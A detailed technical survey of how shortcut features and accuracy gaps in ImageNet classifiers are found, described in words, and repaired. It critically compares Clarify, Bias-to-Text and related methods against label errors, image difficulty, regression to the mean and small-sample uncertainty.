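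For at least some of the 31 classes, there is no evidence that the low-accuracy split is rare in training or that rarity caused the low accuracy. The retraining doesn't require the split to be rare, because it gives more weight to whichever half has the higher loss. But without counts of the training images in each half, one can't say that the classifier fails on these images because it learned a correlation that doesn't hold for them.

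### Accuracy before and after retraining

Retraining on the same photographs, weighted differently, raised average accuracy over the 31 minority splits from 21.1% to 28.7%. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2%.

That loss is small compared with the 1 to 3 points lost by tuning on low-ranked images in *Spuriosity Rankings*. However, that tuning covered 357 classes and nearly closed the gap between high-ranked and low-ranked images. Clarify adjusted only 31 classes, and the retrained classifier still got about seven in ten minority images wrong. The weights may not have been enough to overcome what the frozen features contain, or CLIP may have put many training images in the wrong half. Some remaining errors may also be defensible answers for images with ambiguous labels.

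Minority accuracy rose by 7.6 points on average, but the change varied a good deal between classes. Lee and colleagues write that it improved in "many classes", so the average isn't a gain to expect in each one. The change in any one class is also very uncertain, because each class has at most 50 validation images and each half has fewer.

Lee and colleagues measured the 31 gaps on the same validation images that the annotators had used to write their phrases. A gap on those images is almost guaranteed, because a positive error score implies one. They therefore repeated the measurement on ImageNet-V2, a newer, separately collected test set for the same 1,000 classes. The original classifier was again less accurate on the minority split in 25 of the 31 classes.

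This is better evidence, because if the phrases had only fitted accidents of the validation set, about half of the gaps would probably have reversed on new photographs. The probability of at least 25 of 31 going in the predicted direction by chance is about 1 in 2,300, so most of the phrases describe images that this classifier misclassifies more often. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model relies on all 31 features, but the six exceptions don't support that. The check also covered only the classifier before retraining. They report the rise to 28.7% only for the original validation set, where some of it could come from having selected splits with unusually low accuracy.

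### Bias-to-Text

Earlier programs for describing errors grouped the misclassified images first and then looked for matching words in a fixed list. The results could be absurd. Lee and colleagues mention one that produced "mammoth" for a task about birds. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, proposed a method called Bias-to-Text that takes the words from the images instead. A captioning program describes each misclassified image in a class, and a second program extracts the words that come up often. Each keyword $a$ then receives a score:

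$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\text{sim}(a,D)$ is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the images in $D$. A word that suits all the images equally well, such as "bird" for waterbirds, scores about zero. "Bamboo" scored 2.85, because the classifier's errors were mostly waterbirds in front of bamboo and other land backgrounds. Across the keywords for waterbirds, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure of the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword.

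Kim and colleagues note that such a keyword is usually the opposite of the feature the classifier relies on. For blond hair in CelebA, the keyword is "man", because the classifier associates blond hair with women. The keyword "car" for sliding doors follows the same pattern.

The keywords can also stand in for group labels. Kim and colleagues used them with CLIP to assign each training image to a group, then trained with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% with the true group labels. CLIP can therefore sort photographs quite reliably by the words "forest" or "man". This gives some support to how Clarify forms its splits, though "wooden barrel" and "shining" are probably harder for CLIP to judge.

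Kim and colleagues looked for pairs of ImageNet classes that CLIP often confused when used without further training. CLIP mistook some ants photographed with flowers for bees. It labeled some horizontal bars in playgrounds as swings, and it tended to fail on plastic bags in the street and notebooks in offices. Kim and colleagues also compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The ResNet had more trouble with busy scenes, whose keywords included "supermarket" and "work out".

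Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the classes where they had found splits. The next table shows five of these classes. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on validation images whose captions contain the top keyword, and the number of such images.

| Class | Clarify phrase | Top Bias-to-Text keyword | Accuracy with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| *spotlight* | shining | street lamp | 0% of 1 |
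| *loupe* | person holding a magnifying glass | black | 0% of 4 |
| *rifle* | wooden barrel | person | 14.3% of 14 |
| *bighorn* | rocky hillside | goat | 5.9% of 17 |
| *academic gown* | many people in robes | person | 25.0% of 24 |

Some keywords are weak because they come from a single caption, and others because they are too close to the class itself. "Goat" picks out bighorn photographs that the classifier nearly always gets wrong, but it mainly shows that both the captioning program and the classifier mistake these sheep for some kind of goat. It doesn't show what to change in the training set. The phrase that Lee and colleagues chose for each class was never the top keyword, and it was among the top ten for only five of the 31 classes.

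They then formed splits from the top keywords and retrained in the same way:

| Source of the splits | Minority accuracy before (%) | Minority accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify phrases | 21.1 | 28.7 |
| Top Bias-to-Text keywords | 45.2 | 44.3 |

The two rows cover different images, so 44.3% isn't a better result than 28.7%. The relevant comparisons are the starting points and the changes. The images found by keyword were much easier, and giving them more weight didn't help.

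The first of those comparisons gives Clarify an advantage. Its annotators chose phrases by the error score, which rises as accuracy above the threshold falls, while Bias-to-Text ranks keywords by a difference between averages. Choosing the keyword with the highest error score might have narrowed the gap between the two methods, and Clarify's search had already computed such scores for up to 50 keywords per class. A fairer comparison would therefore be between the best automatic keyword and the phrase that a person preferred to it.

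The disagreement about the role of people is smaller than it appears in the table. Kim and colleagues write that their method is meant to assist human judgment, not fully automate it. Lee and colleagues took the idea of suggesting keywords from Bias-to-Text and recommend combining the two approaches.

### Were these the first known shortcuts in ImageNet?

In *Clarify* (2024), Lee and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, ImageNet had no previously known spurious correlations. This was incorrect, since such correlations had been documented for several years. Singla and Feizi published the first labels for Salient ImageNet in 2021, and Neuhaus and colleagues listed hundreds of spurious features in 2022. Li and colleagues had also measured the effect of the watermark on cartons. *SLANT* (2024), a toolkit for finding misleading logos, treats the carton watermark as an established result.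 *Clarify* itself cites the papers by Neuhaus and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues make the narrower claim that no earlier work had identified these 31 features. This is more plausible but has at least one near exception. Lee and colleagues list "desk and laptop" for *mouse*, and Kim and colleagues report "desk" as a keyword for photographs of a computer mouse that CLIP labeled as a desktop computer. *Space bar* was also one of the classes in Hard ImageNet.

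The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but because of it Lee and colleagues missed a useful test. They could have checked whether annotators using Clarify would rediscover the graffiti on freight cars or the feeders near hummingbirds. They ran that kind of test on Waterbirds and CelebA, where they knew the answer in advance.

### Later systems that use words

Several newer methods also describe ImageNet failures in words. SpurLens, covered earlier, is one of them. Two others start from different evidence.

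*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts from descriptions of all the images instead of from the errors. GPT proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, such as color, clutter and sharpness, and tags every image for each attribute. The program then searches for combinations of three tags that at least ten images share, and reports those with accuracy at least 20 points below the overall accuracy. It drops a combination as soon as too few images share it, because adding another tag can't make the group larger.

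Their ImageNet test covered only five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. The program reported 1,086 such combinations for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. One of the ResNet-18 combinations describes white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the model tends to confuse with polar bears. The combinations overlap heavily and some will be chance results, so they aren't a thousand separate problems. If the classifier's true accuracy on a group of ten images were 78%, its overall accuracy in their repair test, the group would still qualify about 5% of the time.

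The repair adds photographs instead of reweighting the existing ones. Adding 500 images chosen to match the worst combinations raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on bears from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) object that methods that learn about shortcuts from validation errors can find only the shortcuts that fail on some validation image. If every validation photograph with firemen also shows a fire truck, a classifier that treats firemen as evidence for *fire truck* makes no errors that would reveal the shortcut. They criticize Bias-to-Text on these grounds, but the objection applies equally to Clarify, since its annotators can only compare the errors shown on the screen.

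Their method, called BEE, looks for shortcuts in the classifier's weights. It places a linear layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 and starts the weights of each class at CLIP's vector for the class name. After training on ImageNet, the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ have moved, and because they are still in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, one can compare them with words. Write $M(a)$ for the vector of a concept $a$, such as "firemen". Its score is

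$$s_k(a)=w_k^\top M(a)-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^\top M(a)$$

A high score means the concept is much closer to this class than to the class it resembles least. The concepts come from captions of the training images, and a language model first removes any that are instances of a class. A cut-off rule then keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the concepts by having an image generator make 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checking them by hand. All figures are percentages.

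| Animal | Added to the picture | Recognised without it | Recognised with it | Predicted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | *Fire truck*, 93.4 |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | *Crossword*, 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | *American lobster*, 37.2 |

In the first row, the classifier labeled nearly every picture of firemen a fire truck, although none contained one. ImageNet has no class for firemen, so *fire truck* is the closest label available, as *hummingbird* is for feeders. The other two rows are less clear. The classifier put most of the dog pictures in neither the dog's class nor the predicted wrong class, so the man or the food may have interfered with recognizing the dog in some other way, for instance by leaving it less room in the picture.

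The pictures also misled networks built without CLIP. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl with firemen and a Swin transformer 81.5%, although both recognised every peafowl without firemen. This supports the view that networks learn the association from ImageNet itself, though some depend on it much more than others. In a smaller test, another generator made 20 pictures of a peafowl with a firefighter. The CLIP-based classifier got half of them right and called the other half fire trucks.

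These three concepts come from long lists, and Păduraru and colleagues don't report how many of the others would pass the same test. On ImageNet, BEE identifies a concept and a class but doesn't produce a minority split, so someone then has to find or generate the photographs.

Other recent systems that describe failures in words have mainly addressed other tasks. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose explanations for errors in detecting and outlining objects, then tests each explanation statistically. *SPELUNKA* (2026) needs no class labels, and found that a model associated smiling with "good person" in photographs of faces.

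## Whether low minority accuracy proves a shortcut

Low accuracy on one part of a class can have causes other than a shortcut. A classifier that gets every sliding door on a car wrong may have learned to expect sliding doors in buildings. In other cases, the labels may be wrong, or the photographs may be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the cue. Someone may also have picked the split because one classifier happened to fail on it, or the split may contain too few photographs to measure accuracy reliably. Each of these problems probably contributes to some of the accuracy gaps in earlier sections.

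### Wrong and overlapping labels

ImageNet's original annotators saw one proposed label per photograph and said whether it fit, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains. Nobody asked them whether another of the 1,000 classes fit equally well or better.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had raters reassess the validation set's labels. They used image models to generate candidate labels, and five raters judged each candidate. The resulting set, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the other 3,163 images have none. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. A ResNet-50 scores 82.9% on ReaL, compared with 76.1% on the original labels, partly because many of its apparent errors were valid answers and partly because the unlabeled images are excluded.

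The newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), again covers the whole validation set and estimates that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. It counts 1,886 images with no object from any ImageNet class and another 4,150 with only objects from classes other than the original label. A third of all images have several valid labels, compared with 14.9% in ReaL, because the annotators at first tried to label every visible object. Only 28,685 of the 50,000 images have exactly one valid label that matches the original. The same group's earlier *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) put the share with several labels at roughly 40%, but for 625 selected classes.

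Audits contain errors too. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier audits and found that about 57% of the validation images appeared in more than one, but the audits agreed on only 33%.

An error rate of 12% can't bring a split down to 21% accuracy, the average for the minority splits in *Clarify*, unless the errors are concentrated there. In some classes they are. Many of the 31 classes in *Clarify* have problems that these audits describe:

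| Class | Phrase in *Clarify* | Problem with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| *weasel* | snow weasel | Only 44% of the validation images have the right label |
| *mushroom* | red | Every agaric is a mushroom, and *agaric* is also a class |
| *projectile* | rocket in a building | Nearly the same as *missile* |
| *bathtub* | person | Every bathtub is also a *tub* |
| *space bar* | computer mouse | Part of a keyboard; keyboards and mice have their own classes |
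| *monitor* | monitor on a desk | Overlaps with *screen*; desks and desktop computers have their own classes |

The phrase that defines a minority split may pick out the photographs where another label is most plausible. For example, the best-known red mushroom, the fly agaric, is an agaric, so a classifier that predicts *agaric* is more precise than the label *mushroom*.

*Monitor* is the clearest candidate for a label problem. Suppose a classifier always chose at random among the labels valid for an image. With $L_i$ for the set of valid labels of image $i$, its expected accuracy on a split $S$ would be

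$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{|L_i|}$$

A classifier that picks at random among a photograph's valid labels would score 50% on photographs of a monitor by itself, if *screen* also counts as valid. Beyer and colleagues show a photograph labeled *monitor* that also contains a mouse, a desk, a desktop computer, a lamp, a couch and a keyboard. On photographs like that one, the classifier would score one in seven, or 14%. A split between plain photographs and crowded ones, which fit the description "monitor on a desk", could therefore have a 36-point accuracy gap even if every prediction were valid.

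For *desktop computer*, choosing at random among the valid labels would score 29.9%, but two of the stronger models in the study scored 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such models have learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. A repair that gives more weight to crowded monitor photographs could similarly teach a classifier to answer *monitor* where *desktop computer* is equally right, without making it rely less on any cue.

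The *sliding door* case is less clear. A van with a sliding door fits that label, but it usually also fits *minivan*, and *car wheel* if a wheel is visible. If the classifier predicted *minivan*, its 0% accuracy on car doors comes from the scoring. If it predicted something that isn't in the picture, the labels don't explain the error. Reading through its predictions would settle this in minutes.

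Wang and colleagues used ReaL to examine the negative gaps in *Spuriosity Rankings*, where accuracy is lower when the cue is present. They compared the five top-ranked and five bottom-ranked of each class's 50 validation images. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the top-ranked images (20 of 25) contained several objects, compared with 8% of the bottom-ranked ones (2 of 25). The rate was 42% for top-ranked images in all classes with gaps below −20 points, and 14% for the whole validation set. Much of the low accuracy on photographs such as the top-ranked car wheels is therefore a labeling problem.

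However, overlapping labels may hide part of the more common positive gaps, where classifiers do worse on images without the cue, rather than cause them. The cue often has a class of its own, so images without it should have fewer valid labels and be easier to get right. Wrong labels could still cause some of these gaps, for instance if the "otters" photographed far from water are more often some other animal.

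Rescoring with corrected labels is the obvious check, but it has two weaknesses. First, Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without asking raters when all the models that proposed labels agreed with it, which happened for 25,111 images. Models that share a shortcut could all agree on *space bar* for a photograph of hands typing, and no rater would see the image. Volkov and colleagues avoided this by having people annotate every image. Second, accepting any valid label can hide a shortcut. A classifier that answers *sports car* for a car wheel gets credit even if it can't recognise the wheel.

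Many errors remain after accounting for label problems. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier study of the errors that models still made on images with several valid labels. Nearly half of these errors were valid alternative labels, but reviewers could readily identify about 40% as real mistakes.

### Photographs that are hard for other reasons

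A photograph without the usual cue may be hard for another reason, such as a small object. A made-up example shows how this can produce a gap. The classifier recognises 80% of large objects and 40% of small ones, and the cue makes no difference:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Large objects | 32 of 40 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Small objects | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 36 of 50 (72%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

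The gap is 24 points, but it disappears when one compares objects of the same size.

Size effects this large are realistic. In the pasted images that Fatima and colleagues made, shrinking a centred object from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, with the background unchanged. Size also affects which object a classifier predicts. Volkov and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in each photograph. On images with several labels, EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested, predicted the class of the largest box 58.8% of the time, the second largest 32.7% and the fifth largest 10.0%. If the original label belongs to one of the smaller objects, the model's prediction will usually be marked wrong. Toys, drawings and other imitations lowered accuracy for all ten models, by up to 9.8 points.

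The best reply is to compare images of equal difficulty. In the same pasted images, the wrong background still lowered accuracy when the objects were the same size, so size doesn't fully explain the drop. The new boxes allow the same comparison on unedited validation images, though they don't record pose or how much of an object is hidden. Difficulty can also hide an accuracy gap when objects are easier to see in the images without the cue, as with some of the lighters in *Spuriosity Rankings*.

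Even when a test is designed to remove context, low accuracy can come from harder images rather than reliance on context. Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph to its labeled objects and attribute the resulting losses in accuracy to the missing scene. EVA-02, for example, fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. But many of the 96,051 crops show minor objects that a model could ignore in the whole image, and small crops are blurry when enlarged. With only the largest object in each image, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points instead of 33.5. Most of the larger drop therefore probably comes from small objects rather than missing surroundings.

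### Splits chosen for their errors

If someone chooses a split because a classifier does badly on it, accuracy on that split will tend to rise at the next measurement even if nothing has improved. Part of the low score reflects lasting difficulty and part is bad luck, because choosing the lowest scores favors splits that were unlucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects retraining because a new classifier will correctly classify some of the borderline photographs that the old one got wrong.

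Let $\mu$ be the average accuracy over all the splits someone might have chosen, and $A$ the original classifier's accuracy on the chosen one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across those splits, between the original classifier's accuracy and that of a retrained one. If the relation is linear and retraining changes neither the average nor the spread, the expected new accuracy and the expected rise are

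$$\mu+\rho\,(A-\mu),\qquad (1-\rho)(\mu-A)$$

In *Clarify*, $A$ was 21.1% and retraining raised it by 7.6 points. The search covered classes with accuracy between 20% and 80%, so suppose $\mu$ is 50%. The expected rise without any real repair is then 2.9 points if $\rho=0.9$, and 7.5 points, nearly the whole gain, if $\rho=0.74$.

A correlation as low as 0.74 seems unlikely here because Lee and colleagues retrained only the last layer on fixed features, and fitting such a layer twice in the same way gives nearly the same classifier. Reweighting the images changes the classifier more, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some, but not all, of the 7.6 points.

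The splits made from automatic keywords are a partial control. Their accuracy fell slightly after the same retraining, so retraining doesn't raise accuracy on every split built from a classifier's errors. But these splits started at about 45%, where the formula predicts a rise of only 1.2 points even at $\rho=0.74$, so a better control would start near 21%.

Studies differ in how far they guard against this problem:

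| Study | What chose the groups | Fresh images or control |
|---|---|---|
| *Clarify* | One classifier's errors | New images for the gap, but not for the repair |
| CounterAnimal | One CLIP model's accuracy | Other models, on the same photographs |
| Spurious ImageNet | False predictions by at least two of four networks | Thirty photographs collected without a network |
| SPARE, insects and frogs | A network's outputs on training images | Validation images with hand-labeled backgrounds |
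| *Spuriosity Rankings* | Neuron activations, not errors | Tuning on random images |
| ImageNet-W | The added watermark | The same photographs without the watermark |

Newly collected test images have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues examined images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That answer disagreed with the corrected labels 4.7% of the time on ImageNet, and with the given labels 11.2% of the time on ImageNet-V2, the newer test set used in *Clarify*. They treat the excess as label errors and estimate that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images are mislabeled. Using the same method, they estimate at least 293 label errors in CounterAnimal.

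These aren't strict lower bounds, because two models that share a shortcut would also agree on a wrong answer. This is a particular concern for CounterAnimal, because some of its photographs were chosen for backgrounds associated with low accuracy. If both models gave the same wrong answer for a polar bear on grass, the method could count it as a labeling error.

### Splits of ten photographs

Suppose a classifier gets 2 of 10 minority photographs right. Its accuracy on the split is 20%, but its accuracy on all photographs of that kind could be quite different. One standard 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

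$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ the number of photographs and $z=1.96$. For 2 out of 10 it runs from about 6% to 51%.

| Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 to 79 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 to 49 |
| 2 of 10 | 20 | 6 to 51 |
| 10 of 50 | 20 | 11 to 33 |
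| 100 of 500 | 20 | 17 to 24 |

Of the ten keywords that Bias-to-Text suggested for *weasel*, eight matched only one or two validation images, so the top rows are not extreme cases. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class, so its splits are even smaller. They are enough to count how many of the gaps in *Clarify* recurred across the 31 classes, but too small to measure any one gap reliably.

When a study compares many classes, some will almost certainly show large accuracy gaps by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% with or without the cue, and it is tested on 10 photographs with the cue and 10 without. Its measured accuracy will be at least 30 points higher on the photographs with the cue about 11% of the time. Across the 357 classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*, about 39 would show a gap that large without any shortcut. Averaging over 89 models doesn't solve this, because all of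 them were tested on the same photographs.

The interval also assumes that the photographs are independent. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images in the *planetarium* class show the same building in Buenos Aires. A classifier that fails on this building may fail on nearly all 34, so they provide little more evidence than a few photographs of it would.

When accuracies are near 50%, each group needs about 200 photographs to bring the standard error of a gap down to 5 points, four times as many as the validation set has for an entire class. Measuring the gap that precisely for a single class requires collecting more photographs. Results can also be pooled across classes, as Lee and colleagues did in reporting the average rise of 7.6 points. If their minority splits averaged 20 photographs, that rise amounts to about one and a half more correctly classified photographs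 per class.

### Tests that separate the explanations

No single comparison rules out every rival explanation, but several together can.

| Test | Expected if the classifier relies on the cue | What else the result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or add the cue in the same photograph | Accuracy changes | The edit damaged the picture or changed which labels are valid |
| Show the cue without the object | The classifier still predicts the class | No better label was available, or the search favored errors |
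| Measure the gap on new photographs | The gap remains | The new photographs share the old label problems or difficulty |
| Repeat the procedure on random splits | Random splits show much smaller gaps and gains | The real split differs in labels or difficulty |

The carton experiment is a good example of the first test. The labels and the boxes were the same with and without the watermark, nobody had chosen the photographs because a classifier got them wrong, and a change of 20 photographs out of 50 is too large to be due to chance. The test works less well when the cue has its own ImageNet class. Putting a van around a sliding door also makes *minivan* a correct answer, so the experimenter has to accept several labels.

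A random-split control has to repeat the selection as well as the retraining. For *Clarify*, this would mean dividing each class at random many times, keeping the division with the highest error score, and retraining on those halves with the same loss. If their average accuracy started near 21% and rose by 7 points, the phrases would have contributed nothing, whereas a rise of 2 points would mean that most of the reported gain was due to the phrases. Random divisions may not produce halves with accuracy that low, but the formula for regression to the mean can then adjust for the different starting point.

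For sliding doors, the first step is to check which labels the classifier predicted for the vans. If most of them aren't *minivan* or another valid label, close-up photographs of van doors would show whether the rest of the vehicle causes the errors. If the classifier still fails on the close-ups, it may need a building in the image, or it may never have learned to recognize van doors. Photographs of the same vans inside a garage or showroom would help distinguish these two explanations.

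## What reweighting does to overall accuracy

Otters usually appear with water in ImageNet's validation photographs, as they do in its training photographs, so reweighting that makes a classifier ignore water removes a clue that usually helps on the test. The loss in overall accuracy depends on how reliably water indicates an otter and how often the classifier needs that clue to choose the right label.

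### Why ignoring a useful cue costs accuracy

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common classes, $y$ and $y'$, from core evidence $x_{\text{core}}$ and a background $a$. If the two cues are independent within each class, Bayes' theorem gives the odds

$$\frac{P(y\mid x_{\text{core}},a)}{P(y'\mid x_{\text{core}},a)}=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a\mid y')}$$

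Suppose the animal is blurred and its appearance favors $y'$ over $y$ by 2 to 1, but the background is nine times as common with $y$ as with $y'$. The odds are then $\tfrac12\times 9=4.5$ to 1 in favor of $y$, a probability of about 82%. A classifier that ignores the background answers $y'$, which is right only about 18% of the time in such cases.

Group-balanced reweighting pushes a classifier towards this swap. It gives both backgrounds equal weight within each class, so the second ratio becomes 1 and the best answer under the new weights depends only on the animal. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods, splits the probability of a class into similar terms. If the test data have the same correlation as the training data, the background term is correct, so removing it makes predictions worse.

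Most photographs aren't blurred, which limits the cost. Suppose the animal settles the answer in 80% of photographs, and in the other 20% it gives only 2-to-1 evidence, which points to the right class two times in three. The background matches the class in 90% of photographs. Accuracies in percent are then:

| Classifier | Background matches | Background misleads | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
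| Uses both cues | 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Ignores the background | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Ignoring the background raises minority accuracy by 13.3 points and lowers overall accuracy by 4.7 points. The drop in overall accuracy depends on how many test photographs have matching backgrounds. If only two-thirds did, both classifiers would score 93.3% overall. With fewer matches, the classifier that ignores the background would score higher.

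Choosing the most probable class given everything in the picture gives the highest average accuracy. Real networks fall short of that, so reducing their reliance on spurious cues doesn't have to lower accuracy. For example, a network might treat a cue that favors a class 9 to 1 as if it favored that class 100 to 1, and correcting this would help on ordinary photographs too. Core risk minimization, which added noise outside the object during training, raised accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 0.6 points.

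### Images gained and lost in *Clarify*

Let $p$ be the minority's share of the test set. The change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta\text{Acc}=p\,\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{min}}+(1-p)\,\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{rest}}$$

When $p$ is tiny, even a large minority gain barely moves the total. In *Clarify*, retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 minority splits by 7.6 points, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues don't report how many photographs the splits contain. If each held 15 of its class's 50 validation photographs, there would be 465 in all, or 0.9% of the 50,000, and the gain would be about 35 photographs. A fall of 0.2 points means 100 fewer correct answers overall, so the classifier must have lost about 135 elsewhere. Other split sizes give different counts:

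| Photographs per split | Minority photographs in all | Gained | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 12 | 112 |
| 15 | 465 | 35 | 135 |
| 30 | 930 | 71 | 171 |

Because of rounding, a reported fall of 0.2 points could represent anywhere from 75 to 125 photographs. Under all these assumptions, the classifier got more photographs newly wrong than newly right.

Overall accuracy doesn't show where the 135 losses fell. If they were all in the majority halves of the same 31 classes, accuracy there dropped by about 12 points, and reweighting largely moved errors from one half of a class to the other. If they were spread over the other 969 classes, accuracy there dropped by only 0.3 points. Even getting all 465 minority photographs right would raise overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

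Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, show that average accuracy can reveal little about worst-group accuracy. They trained classifiers on small subsets of Waterbirds. As random subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. When different selection rules each kept 10% of the images, the classifiers had similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies. Some rules selected more of the images that break the correlation, but this didn't reliably make the classifier more robust.

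The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. In *Change is Hard*, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available, averaged over six data sets. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which also doesn't need group labels, reduced that gap to 1.8 points.

### The repairs side by side

The table lists repairs from earlier sections, with changes in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

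| Repair | Improvement on the targeted weakness | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer refitted with stylised images | Shape answers up 9.8, compared with an ordinary refit | 0.0, compared with an ordinary refit |
| Last Layer Ensemble, ResNet-50 | Watermark gap from −25.4 to −6.2 | −0.14 |
| Tuning on low-ranked images | Spurious gap narrowed by 10 to 20 | −1 to −3 |
| Core risk minimization | Accuracy with noise outside the object up 11.9 | +0.6 |
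| SpuFix, ResNet-101 | mAUC from 0.748 to 0.795 | 0.0 |
| SPARE, Restricted ImageNet | Insect minority up 1.2, frog minority up 11.5 | −0.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, SpuCoAnimals | Worst group up 33.1 | −15.6 |
| *Clarify* | Minority splits up 7.6 | −0.2 |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because they report different measures. Only the last three report accuracy on minority photographs. The gap between majority and minority accuracy can narrow because majority accuracy fell, and mAUC can rise without changing any predicted class. Overall accuracy covers nine classes for SPARE, four for SpuCoAnimals and 1,000 for most of the others. Several repairs were also tested with the same edits, neurons or directions used to make them, which favors those repairs.

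The comparison also depends on how many classes each repair targets. If the whole loss fell in the targeted classes, accuracy in those classes would have dropped by 6.5 points with *Clarify* (100 of 1,550 photographs) and by 2.8 to 8.4 points with tuning on low-ranked images (500 to 1,500 of 17,850), so *Clarify*'s loss was no smaller by this measure.

Reweighting produces both the largest gain in minority-group accuracy and the largest drop in overall accuracy on SpuCoAnimals. The dataset's labels are inconsistent, so it resembles the version of the worked example in which most of the animals are blurred.

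### Waterbirds and CelebA

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the groups cover the whole data set and are large enough to measure, so reducing a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation visibly changes its average accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared several methods that train a last layer on features from a CLIP ResNet-50. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
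|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.0 | 63.4 | 95.4 | 31.1 |
| Class balancing | 95.2 | 48.6 | 93.4 | 65.8 |
| *Clarify*, average participant | 84.1 | 69.8 | 93.2 | 83.7 |
| *Clarify*, best participant | 90.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.8 | 78.7 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.1 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 89.2 |

Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group by 15.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 5.2. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 59.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. Class balancing, which needs no group labels, could produce more than half of the CelebA gain because blond hair is rare in that data set, but it lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

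A poor split can greatly reduce overall accuracy. On Waterbirds, the participants' phrases raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by 11.9. Even these figures overstate how well the phrases worked, because they use only the phrase from each person that gave the highest worst-group accuracy.

Whether a repair appears to raise or lower overall accuracy can depend on whether the average is plain or weighted by each group's share of the training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report a plain average over the Waterbirds test images, half of which have a background unusual for the bird, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The last row below weights their group accuracies, in percent, by the training shares.

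| Group | Share of training images | Standard training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0 | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0 | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Average over the test images | | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Average by training shares | | 98.1 | 95.3 |

The same retraining raises estimated accuracy by 2.4 points for data where background and bird are unrelated, and lowers it by 2.8 points for data where the training correlation still holds. Both averages are legitimate, but ImageNet's validation set is of the second kind, so its overall accuracy will tend to make such a repair look bad.

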